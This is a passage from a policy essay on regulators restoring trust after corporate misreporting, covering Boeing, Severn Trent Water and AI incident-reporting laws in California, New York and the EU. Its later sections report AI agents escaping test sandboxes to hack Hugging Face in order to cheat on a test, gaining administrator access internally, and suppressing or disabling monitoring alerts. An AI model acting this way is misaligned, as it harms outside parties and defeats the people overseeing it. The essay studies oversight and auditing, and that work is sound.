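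Prosecutors did not require an independent monitor for Boeing because, they reasoned, the misconduct was not widespread and senior managers had not facilitated it. They also noted that other Boeing staff had told the airworthiness group about the change, and that the company had improved its compliance programme and would report to them on its progress.

Those reasons were more useful for judging Boeing's guilt than for judging whether it could supervise itself. The number of people involved in a deception does not show whether the company would catch the next one. Boeing's behaviour during the investigation was also a poor sign. According to the same agreement, Boeing "frustrated" the investigation for six months before it began to cooperate.

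On 5 January 2024, two days before the three-year term ended, a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Prosecutors had six months after the term to decide whether Boeing had kept its promises, and in May they decided it had not. The case then went through these steps, most of which appear in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*.

| Date | What happened |
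|---|---|
| May 2024 | Prosecutors tell the court that Boeing has breached the 2021 agreement |
| July 2024 | Boeing agrees to plead guilty and accept an independent monitor |
| December 2024 | Judge Reed O'Connor rejects the plea agreement |
| May 2025 | Prosecutors agree to drop the charge, and Boeing agrees to hire a compliance consultant |
| November 2025 | O'Connor dismisses the charge, while criticising the agreement |
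| March 2026 | The Fifth Circuit denies the families' petitions |
| May 2026 | The Fifth Circuit declines to rehear the case |

Prosecutors explained the breach in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025). Boeing had addressed the MCAS problem directly by training its staff to be open with regulators and tightening control of formal communications with them. But it had not extended its anti-fraud programme far enough into its factories. When Boeing applies for an airworthiness certificate, an employee relies on factory records of how workers built the aircraft to state to the FAA that it matches its approved design and is safe to fly. Boeing knew of risks to the accuracy of those records but did not do enough to address them.

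One risk was out-of-sequence work, in which mechanics skip or botch a step and someone has to fix it later, sometimes by removing parts already installed. Boeing's policy required a written record of each removal. Between 2021 and 2023, its own safety assessments found that out-of-sequence work could lead it to deliver an unairworthy aircraft. Its compliance department took no part in those assessments, so nobody there considered whether the same work could also lead to false records. Prosecutors also said that senior executives had prioritized moving aircraft through the factory over reducing such work.

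The breach finding concerned weak controls, and prosecutors did not need to show that Boeing had deceived the FAA again. The finding is still evidence against their 2021 decision not to require a monitor. Boeing had fixed the part of the company that misled the FAA but left a similar weakness elsewhere, which a monitor with a broad enough remit might have noticed. General Motors' monitor had a narrow remit, so requiring a monitor at Boeing would not have guaranteed that the weakness was found.

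O'Connor rejected the 2024 plea agreement partly because Boeing could have vetoed the government's choice of monitor. Under the agreement that replaced it, Boeing selects its own consultant, who reports to prosecutors. In his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas, 2025), O'Connor wrote that the government had first insisted Boeing could not fix its culture alone, and now expected it to do so with a consultant it chose. He agreed with the families that the agreement did not secure the accountability needed to keep passengers safe. He dismissed the charge anyway, because the law did not allow him to replace the prosecutors' judgement of the public interest with his own.

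O'Connor's criticism is persuasive on independence, but prosecutors had newer evidence than he acknowledged. They had continued to review Boeing's programme after the breach and had discussed it with the FAA, which had watched the company much more closely since January 2024. Boeing also agreed to pay a further $243.6 million, which brought its total fine to the legal maximum, and $444.5 million more to the families. It must spend at least $455 million on compliance, quality and safety.

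The Fifth Circuit rejected the families' appeal without deciding whether the consultant was an adequate substitute. It held that prosecutors had consulted the families properly and that it had no power to review the dismissal. It later refused to rehear the case, as Curley (2026) reported in *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*. The agreement lasts two years from its signing or from the consultant's appointment, whichever is later, so it will run until at least the end of May 2027. Boeing's chief executive must then certify that the company has told prosecutors of any evidence of fraud against a regulator, and a false certificate would be a crime.

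No individual has been convicted over MCAS. A jury acquitted the former chief technical pilot of all charges in March 2022, according to an update to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Boeing 737 MAX Chief Technical Pilot Indicted for Fraud*. According to O'Connor, the pilot's main defence was that he was a scapegoat for company-wide failures.

### How the FAA returned Boeing's authority

The FAA lets some manufacturers do certification work on its behalf. At Boeing, a unit meant to be independent of the rest of the company can issue the airworthiness certificate each aircraft needs before delivery. The FAA's own inspectors took over that task for the 737 MAX in 2019, after the two crashes, and for the 787 in 2022, because of production problems.

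The FAA returned Boeing's authority to issue airworthiness certificates in two stages. FAA (2025) announced that from 29 September 2025 Boeing could issue certificates for some 737 MAX and 787 aircraft, alternating weeks with the agency. In October the FAA let Boeing increase 737 MAX production but said its oversight of the factories would not change, Fortune (2025) reported. FAA (2026) then announced that Boeing could issue certificates for all 737 MAX and 787 aircraft from 20 July 2026. Over the previous eight months, the agency's findings on production quality had been comparable whether Boeing or the FAA issued the certificates.

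The alternating weeks let the FAA compare Boeing's inspection results with its own before relying on them. Both groups saw aircraft from the same factories in the same months, so a general change in quality should have affected both counts. If FAA inspectors had found 40 faults during their weeks and Boeing's unit had found only 20 in a similar number of aircraft, the most likely explanation would have been that Boeing's unit was missing faults or letting them pass.

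The FAA gave no figures in its announcement and did not explain what it counted as comparable. Boeing also knew which weeks were its own, so it may have been more careful during those weeks than it will be later. The FAA has said it will continue its inspections and audits. It also had a practical reason to hand the work back, since inspectors who no longer issue every certificate can spend more time looking for problems earlier in production.

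Claims Journal's *FAA Letting Boeing Resume Clearing 737, 787 Jets to Fly* (2026) describes the decision as a sign of Boeing's progress in regaining its regulators' trust. That is correct in one important respect, because the FAA now relies on Boeing for certificates that it previously insisted on issuing itself. Those certificates are also the statements that prosecutors had worried about in 2024. But the FAA had not withdrawn Boeing's authority to issue them as a punishment for misleading the FAA's training group, and neither of its announcements about restoring that authority mentions MCAS. Eight months of good findings from the factory do not show whether a Boeing pilot would now tell the FAA about an awkward design change.

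### Severn Trent Water and its false data

Gillespie, Dietz and Lockey (2014) studied a fuller recovery, that of Severn Trent Water, in *Organizational Reintegration and Trust Repair after an Integrity Violation*. Severn Trent supplies about four million homes and businesses in Britain, and its customers cannot switch to another company. The regulator, Ofwat, therefore sets performance targets and limits prices. To do this it uses data supplied by the water companies, and it does not have the staff to audit that data. Between 2000 and 2005, Severn Trent gave Ofwat false figures.

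Gillespie and colleagues interviewed five senior managers and a trade union official, and read 14 internal documents, 241 press reports, and publications by Ofwat and others. Two of the researchers analysed the material separately to establish what had happened, then compared it with two theories of how organisations recover from scandals. Under both theories, an organisation should find out what went wrong, explain it honestly, accept punishment and make reforms.

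The case is useful because two different boards handled similar problems at the same company. In 2004 an employee complained that managers had told him to manipulate data on leaks and bad debts. The board denied the allegations, but told Ofwat about them and ordered an inquiry. It gave the work to the auditors who had just approved the company's accounts, and senior managers repeatedly rewrote the findings. Ofwat received only an edited summary. The company began disciplinary proceedings against the employee, who took his evidence to a newspaper that November.

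Most of the board left in early 2005. A year later, the new directors learned that the customer relations department had also been falsifying data. Staff had two sets of manuals, one describing what they really did and an official one to put out if inspectors came. The new board told Ofwat, agreed the scope of an internal investigation with it, and promised to disclose everything. Investigators interviewed 30 people over six months, and outside assessors checked the findings. When the investigators found a document explaining the scheme, the company gave it to Ofwat at once.

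The company also did the following:

- It apologised publicly and offered customers £10.6 million in refunds before anyone ordered it to.
- It accepted a £35.8 million fine from Ofwat and a £2 million criminal fine without appealing.
- It linked each director's work to 20 published performance measures.
- Its senior managers told staff in groups of 50 that the company was guilty, and asked whether they had ever cut corners themselves.
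- It changed its whistleblowing policy and compensated the employee who had complained.

Gillespie and colleagues argue that the contrast between the boards shows the value of openness. The contrast is good evidence that the first board's defensiveness backfired, because the incomplete inquiry led the employee to go to the press, but it is weaker evidence that openness helped the second board. The Serious Fraud Office, which prosecutes major fraud in Britain, was already investigating when the customer relations problem came to light, so hiding the problem would have been riskier than in 2004. The new board also differed less from the old one than it first appears, since the disciplinary hearing against the whistleblower went ahead in March 2006, more than a year after most of the old directors had left.

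The company's openness didn't keep its fines small, either. The criminal court halved its fine from £4 million to £2 million because it had cooperated and pleaded guilty early. But Ofwat fined it £35.8 million over the customer relations data, a problem the company had reported itself. Gillespie and colleagues note that this was proportionately less than other water companies paid for similar conduct, which suggests that coming forward reduced the fine somewhat.

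### Did Ofwat trust Severn Trent again?

The main evidence of recovery is the company's performance. These are some of the figures Gillespie and colleagues collected, mostly from Severn Trent's annual reports and Ofwat's industry comparisons.

| Measure | 2004–05 | 2006–07 | 2008–09 | 2009–10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service score, out of 38 | 38, from misleading data | 4 | 38 | 37 |
| Written complaints per 1,000 properties | 5.10 | 19.06 | 6.44 | 4.95 |
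| Leaks, in megalitres a day (target) | 505 (505) | 524 (505) | 492 (500) | 497 (500) |
| Employee motivation | No figure | 76% | 83% | 74% |

These figures can't settle the question. As the top row shows, Severn Trent had a perfect customer service score both in 2004–05, when it came from misleading data, and in 2008–09, after the reforms. A regulator that saw only the two scores could not tell which to believe. A company can also improve its service and still exaggerate. The second score was more credible because the company had changed how it collected and checked its data, but Gillespie and colleagues give less detail about that change.

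Other evidence comes from people outside both Severn Trent and the regulator it had deceived. The judge who imposed the criminal fine said that the company had "put its house in order". A consumer watchdog that had criticised the company began to praise it, and a panel including consumer bodies, investors and trade journalists named it Utility of the Year in 2009.

Ofwat's willingness to let Severn Trent investigate itself in 2006 is weaker evidence of renewed trust than Gillespie and colleagues take it to be. Ofwat agreed to this at the start of the investigation, before most of the reforms and only a few months after referring the company to the Serious Fraud Office. It may have agreed because it was short of staff and had outside assessors to rely on. The researchers did not interview anyone from Ofwat, so its reasons can only be inferred. A better test would be whether Ofwat later checked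 Severn Trent's figures less often than it had during the scandal, or no more often than it checked competitors' figures.

The interviews may also be biased, because all but one of the interviewees were managers looking back on the recovery, with an interest in describing it as a success. Gillespie and colleagues acknowledge this risk but thought it small because the managers were candid and documents supported the main themes. The company's monopoly may matter more, because its customers could not leave, which gave it years to improve that a competitive business might not have had.

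The recovery did not extend to the whole group. In 2010 the Drinking Water Inspectorate found fabricated results and records completed after the event at a laboratory business owned by the same parent company. The parent cooperated quickly and dismissed two senior people, but in 2012 it agreed to sell the business. Boeing had similar trouble after 2021, when it improved the team that had misled the FAA but not its controls over factory records. A regulator that sees one department reform should be slow to assume that others have too.

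### What the three cases share

All three companies accepted criminal responsibility after the authorities had started to investigate, and all three changed their leaders. Gillespie and colleagues propose that replacing senior managers makes recovery faster and more likely, because people implicated in a scandal find it hard to investigate it honestly. That makes sense, and Severn Trent is a good example. New leaders may be necessary in some cases, but they are not enough. Prosecutors credited Boeing with significant changes to its top leadership in 2021, but found it in breach three years later. Cruise replaced much of its leadership within months and never got its driverless permits back.

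The authorities also tended to measure how well a company made its product or served its customers, and paid less attention to whether its statements were complete. The FAA came closest to directly testing whether Boeing's statements were reliable, when it shared the issuing of certificates with the company. Ofwat could see complaints fall, and most of the DMV's questions to Cruise were about the car. Performance is easier to measure than honesty, and it matters more to the public from day to day. But a company that lies about a product can still make a good one, and experiments on trust suggest that good conduct repairs less of the damage when a breach of trust involved a lie.

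The most useful difference between the cases is that Boeing and the water company Severn Trent could keep operating while their regulators watched them, but Cruise's driverless cars stayed off the road. FAA inspectors issued Boeing's certificates, so the company kept delivering aircraft and the agency learned how well it was building them. Keeping Cruise's driverless cars off the road protected the public but produced no new evidence about how Cruise would report a driverless crash. Supervised testing could have supplied some of that evidence if the DMV had compared Cruise's account of every incident with the full recordings. To give a suspended company a real chance of returning, a regulator needs some limited, safe activity to watch.

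Boeing and Severn Trent are not good evidence that recovery is usual, because their regulators could not easily do without them. Boeing is one of two companies that dominate the market for large airliners, and Severn Trent had a regional monopoly. A start-up with a dozen competitors is in a much weaker position, and regulators may have no reason to spend years helping it regain their trust.

### The companies that nobody studies

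Researchers are also more likely to hear about recoveries. Gillespie and colleagues chose Severn Trent partly because its leaders were willing to give interviews and share internal documents. Managers have good reason to cooperate when their company has recovered and won an award. If a company did not recover, its managers may have left or be facing lawsuits, and the company may no longer exist.

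Suppose 100 companies mislead their regulators, and 25 eventually regain trust. If researchers can get access to 60 per cent of the companies that recover but only 4 per cent of the others, they will study 15 recoveries and three failures. A reader of those 18 studies would think that 83 per cent of companies recover, when only 25 per cent do.

The same bias can make a popular remedy look effective. If all 100 companies dismissed their chief executives, every successful company in the studies would have done so, and readers could easily credit the dismissals for the success. Only a comparison with the companies that failed to regain trust would show that they had dismissed their chief executives too.

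Southern Water, another water company, offers such a comparison. Gillespie and colleagues mention in a footnote that it and Thames Water were engaging in dubious reporting at the same time as Severn Trent. In 2019 Ofwat announced £126 million in penalties and customer rebates against Southern Water for failures that included deliberately misreporting how its sewage works had performed between 2010 and 2017. The company had the same regulator as Severn Trent and a similar monopoly, so those factors can't explain why Severn Trent apparently recovered while Southern Water misreported again. Studying both companies would reveal more about which reforms work than another account of a success.

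The FDA's list of companies whose data it doubts avoids part of this problem, because it includes firms that stayed on it for years as well as those that came off. Other regulators could publish a similar list, giving the date each company lost their trust, what they asked it to prove, and whether it did. Such a list should record cases like Cruise separately, because counting them as failures would exaggerate how hard it is to satisfy a regulator, while leaving them out would hide that some companies run out of money or patience before they can regain trust.

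## Can these methods work for developers of general-purpose AI models?

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can write text and software and, as "agents", carry out long tasks with little supervision. California and the European Union already require developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, and New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The methods regulators use for robotaxis apply only partly to these developers, because the new laws leave out many events a regulator would want to know about, and often nobody outside the company sees an incident happen.

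### What the three laws require

California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), it covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties. A company that trains all its models with less computing power is exempt, however capable the models are.

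Developers must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, or alters or steals them, and a person dies or is injured;
- the developer loses control of a model, with the same result;
- a catastrophic risk comes about, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, from a single incident;
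- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring.

The last kind counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

New York's governor signed a late rewrite of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki. The final text aligns some key definitions with California's but keeps a much shorter deadline, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The maximum penalties below are from IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*.

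| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Incidents | The four kinds above | Definitions partly aligned with California's | Serious harm to people, property, the environment, infrastructure or fundamental rights; serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
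| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, an appropriate authority | The state, with a new oversight office in its financial regulator | The European Commission's AI Office |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The EU AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", but sets no fixed deadline. A voluntary code of practice published in 2025 allows two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. The code's signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, according to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, but the longer delays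 it granted, to December 2027 and August 2028, apply to a separate category of "high-risk" systems, such as recruitment software.

The federal government opposes the state laws. In an order in late 2025, the White House threatened states with lawsuits and cuts to broadband funding over their AI laws, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. New York went ahead with its law anyway, and Illinois passed one in 2026.

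### Weak rules on false and incomplete reports

California bars large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how they manage it and whether they follow their own safety framework, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The rule does not mention incident reports, but a false one would often break it. New York's original text was closer to the problem Cruise posed. It covered knowing omissions as well as false statements in documents produced under the Act, according to an earlier National Law Review summary. The EU fine covers incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to the Commission's formal requests for information.

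According to CounselStack's copy of the statute, an SB 53 report needs only four things: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it involved internal use of the model. A developer could supply all four and still leave out a fact as important as the dragging in the Cruise case. Developers that learn more after filing may amend their reports but don't have to, whereas robotaxi companies must send NHTSA new material information about their more serious crashes.

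The 15-day reporting period starts when the developer "discovers" the incident. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* points out that the Act doesn't define that word. A developer might argue that it hasn't discovered an incident until its engineers finish investigating, which could take months. Under NHTSA's order, an unconfirmed complaint or a news story is enough to start the reporting period.

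California's penalties are also small for companies of this size. A fine of $1 million is less than a day's revenue for a company that earns $500 million a year. If an honest report would cost a developer $10 million, as in the earlier example, a single $1 million fine makes reporting cheaper than hiding the problem only when the chance of detection is above 91 per cent. The EU's maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion is €600 million. If the company expected to pay that much if caught, a 2 per cent chance of detection would deter it from hiding a €10 million problem.

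### The Hugging Face hack

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could carry out cyberattacks. The models were supposed to be in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the internet. They got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, using stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) reported that, according to OpenAI, the models were looking for secret information to help them cheat on the test.

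Hugging Face detected and disclosed the intrusion before anyone had publicly connected it to OpenAI. OpenAI then traced the attack to its own models and announced this on 21 July. Some observers praised the company for its frankness, according to Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*.

California said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). This is unsurprising given the law's definitions, because although OpenAI had lost control of its models, there is no report that anyone was hurt or that the damage came near $1 billion. By contrast, a robotaxi company has to tell NHTSA about many crashes that only dent a bumper.

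Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks the governor should have signed his broader earlier bill. OpenAI also wants changes, and has asked California to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose its confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had disclosed in July that its models had broken out of test environments and entered three outside organisations.

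A duty to monitor would help, but a lower reporting threshold matters more. A developer that monitors its models perfectly can still withhold an incident if nobody was injured. But the threshold shouldn't be so low that officials receive a report every time an agent opens the wrong file. One workable rule would require developers to report any case in which a model gains access to an outside system without permission, whether or not it does damage. That rule would have covered the Hugging Face incident, and the developer could decide whether it applied without first estimating a catastrophic risk.

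### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened a formal investigation into the hack and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). He sued OpenAI on 16 November. The department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair-competition and public-nuisance laws and mainly alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards.

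The state also accuses OpenAI of withholding information. OpenAI had told Bonta's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but, by the state's account, refused to give detailed information about all the incidents it knew of. It answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The state alleges that in one internal incident, agents gained administrator-level access to critical OpenAI systems.

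OpenAI denies stonewalling. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the company had briefed the attorney general's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the Hugging Face hack (Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). The state points to a June incident in which an OpenAI agent hacked into an Australian government health statistics portal. Pusateri told the Associated Press that OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports, and that the suit singled the company out over a problem every major lab has found (Associated Press, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*).

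Unlike Cruise, OpenAI made its worst known incident public itself. The state lacks an account of the other 80 or so. Officials can learn little from the total, since a "loss of control" could mean an agent that ignored an instruction for ten seconds or one that broke into a hospital. OpenAI's claim that none was as bad as the Hugging Face incident may be true, but the state can't check it from a total. But only about seven weeks passed between the September subpoena and the suit, and Tesla has taken longer than that to answer NHTSA. If OpenAI was still gathering records, the state may have mistaken slowness for refusal, though the redactions are harder to explain that way.

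The suit could produce a better account than SB 53 has. Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Myrow that OpenAI might have to hand over enough evidence to show what happened, though a settlement could end the case first. The fines may matter less. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 per violation. The total would be only about $200,000 if a court counted each loss of control once, but it could count violations differently. The state also wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them.

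### The Midas Project's complaint

The first public accusation under SB 53 concerned a safety commitment, not an incident. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed that OpenAI had broken the Act by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, describes the group's argument. SB 53 requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. OpenAI's framework called for special safeguards against misbehavior once a model reached "high" cybersecurity risk. OpenAI had put GPT-5.3-Codex in that category but, according to the group, released it without the safeguards.

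OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It said the safeguards applied only if a model could also work independently over long periods, which its tests suggested this one could not do. It admitted that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive way to measure such independence. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, read the same documents and did not find them ambiguous.

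The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. If the Midas Project was right, OpenAI's statement that it had complied could break the rule against misleading statements. But OpenAI was interpreting a framework it had written, whereas Cruise was subject to NHTSA's definition of a crash.

No developer is publicly known to have been penalized for misreporting an incident under any of the three laws. This is weak evidence that developers report honestly, because New York's law has not taken effect, the EU has been able to fine them for only four months, and California's threshold excludes most incidents. British Columbia has also sued OpenAI, alleging that it failed to report violent activity by a ChatGPT user who later carried out a school shooting, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). That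 case concerns a user's conduct rather than a failure of the company's model.

### How models differ from robotaxis

A robotaxi crash leaves a damaged car in a public street, and often an injured person who can talk to a lawyer. The Hugging Face hack also left evidence outside OpenAI, because Hugging Face noticed the attack and had its own records. OpenAI says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. But if agents take over a developer's internal systems, there may be no outside victim, and the company's logs may be the only evidence.

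The logs may also be incomplete. In October, according to the Associated Press, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. The most serious incidents could be the least likely to leave an alert, especially if the misbehaviour includes disabling the monitor, just as a crash that destroys a car's transmitter may go unreported.

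Regulators also have fewer permissions to withdraw from AI developers. California could suspend Cruise's permit, but SB 53 does not require a permit to release a model, so the state must ask a court to order changes, which takes much longer. Even a permit requirement for releases would not have prevented the Hugging Face hack, because at least one of the models involved had not been released. To stop that kind of incident, a regulator would need authority over testing inside the company.

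Finally, officials can compare a robotaxi company's crashes with the miles its cars have driven, but there is no agreed equivalent of miles driven for AI models. Eighty losses of control would be alarming in 10,000 test runs, but in 10 million they might reflect an unusually thorough search.

### Which remedies carry over

Preserving logs is the most useful and cheapest remedy to copy. Myrow reports that fifteen other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its Hugging Face records. A demand made after the event can't recover what a company has already deleted, so the law should set a minimum period for keeping logs. Developers should also store the logs where the models can't alter them, a precaution robotaxi companies have not needed.

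Reports of AI incidents are harder for outsiders to audit than crash reports. Suppose a developer runs agents 10 million times in a year and 80 of those runs go seriously wrong. An auditor who reads 1,000 runs at random has less than a 1 per cent chance of seeing any of them. For a 95 per cent chance, the auditor would have to read about 375,000. Software could do the reading, but METR told Congress that many developers already rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). An auditor using similar software might miss the same incidents.

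Planting some incidents and checking whether the company catches them would be more efficient. If an auditor stages 50 harmless escapes and the developer's staff detect and log 40, they catch about 80 per cent. If they also found 80 real escapes that year, the true total is probably near 100. The estimate is too low if real escapes are harder to spot than staged ones, which is likely when a model conceals its actions. Still, it gives a regulator a figure that does not depend on the company's word.

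Illinois has passed the first US law to require outside safety auditors, according to KTVU. New York dropped that requirement from its final text, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objected that California would depend on news stories, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions to detect violations. The objection has proved fairly accurate, since California's suit followed an attack that the victim discovered.

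Whistleblowers matter more here than in the robotaxi industry because an employee may be the only witness. SB 53 bans retaliation and requires large developers to provide an anonymous reporting channel. If an employee shows that retaliation contributed to how the company treated them, the company must prove it had legitimate reasons. But Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that the law protects only "covered employees" and that late amendments narrowed that group. At Cruise, a contractor was the first person to find physical evidence of the dragging. MultiState says the final text of New York's law left out whistleblower protections, but AI Law Wiki lists them.

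Sign-off by a named officer would transfer easily to AI developers, and it is not among the four items in an SB 53 report. But the officer needs to sign a specific claim that investigators could later prove false, such as "This is every case we found in which a model reached an outside system without permission." Signing "We have reported every critical safety incident" is nearly worthless while people dispute what "critical safety incident" covers.

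Government institutes that test models, such as Britain's AI Security Institute, can check what a model can do and whether its safeguards hold. Like tests of a robotaxi's new software, these checks can't show whether an incident report was complete. But the institutes could run the planted-incident audits, since they already have people who know how to make a model misbehave.

*Trust but Verify*, a November report on putting SB 53 into practice, supports combining company disclosure with government checks. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue that California needs a stronger system for evaluating models and must ensure it receives enough information about serious incidents. One of the writers has since joined Anthropic and another has joined the California office that receives incident reports, so few experts in the field stay outside both industry and government for long.

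### Developers' objections

Developers regard much of what an investigator would want as a trade secret. xAI has made that argument in court against a different California law, which requires companies to describe their training data publicly, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The objection is weaker against SB 53, because incident reports go to officials and are exempt from public-records requests. But this secrecy also prevents victims from comparing the company's account with their own records, as passengers could once Tesla released its crash narratives. Officials could show each victim the part of a report that concerns them without publishing the rest.

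Security is a better reason for caution. A full account of how a model escaped might include an unrepaired software flaw, and a government database of such accounts would attract hackers. California tells its agencies to consider trade secrets, public safety and cybersecurity when they share reports, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). A developer could report the basic facts at once and explain the escape method after repairing the flaw, or let officials read about the method on its premises. Neither risk justifies hiding from the regulator that the incident happened.

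The cost argument is weaker for larger companies. A $5 million audit would be 1 per cent of revenue for a developer that only just counts as large, and much less for OpenAI. It could ruin a small company, but SB 53 requires small frontier developers to report incidents too. Reporting the same incident in California, New York and Brussels, with different forms and deadlines, is a nuisance that a shared form could reduce. Each authority should still receive its own copy and be able to ask its own questions, so that officials can compare the answers.
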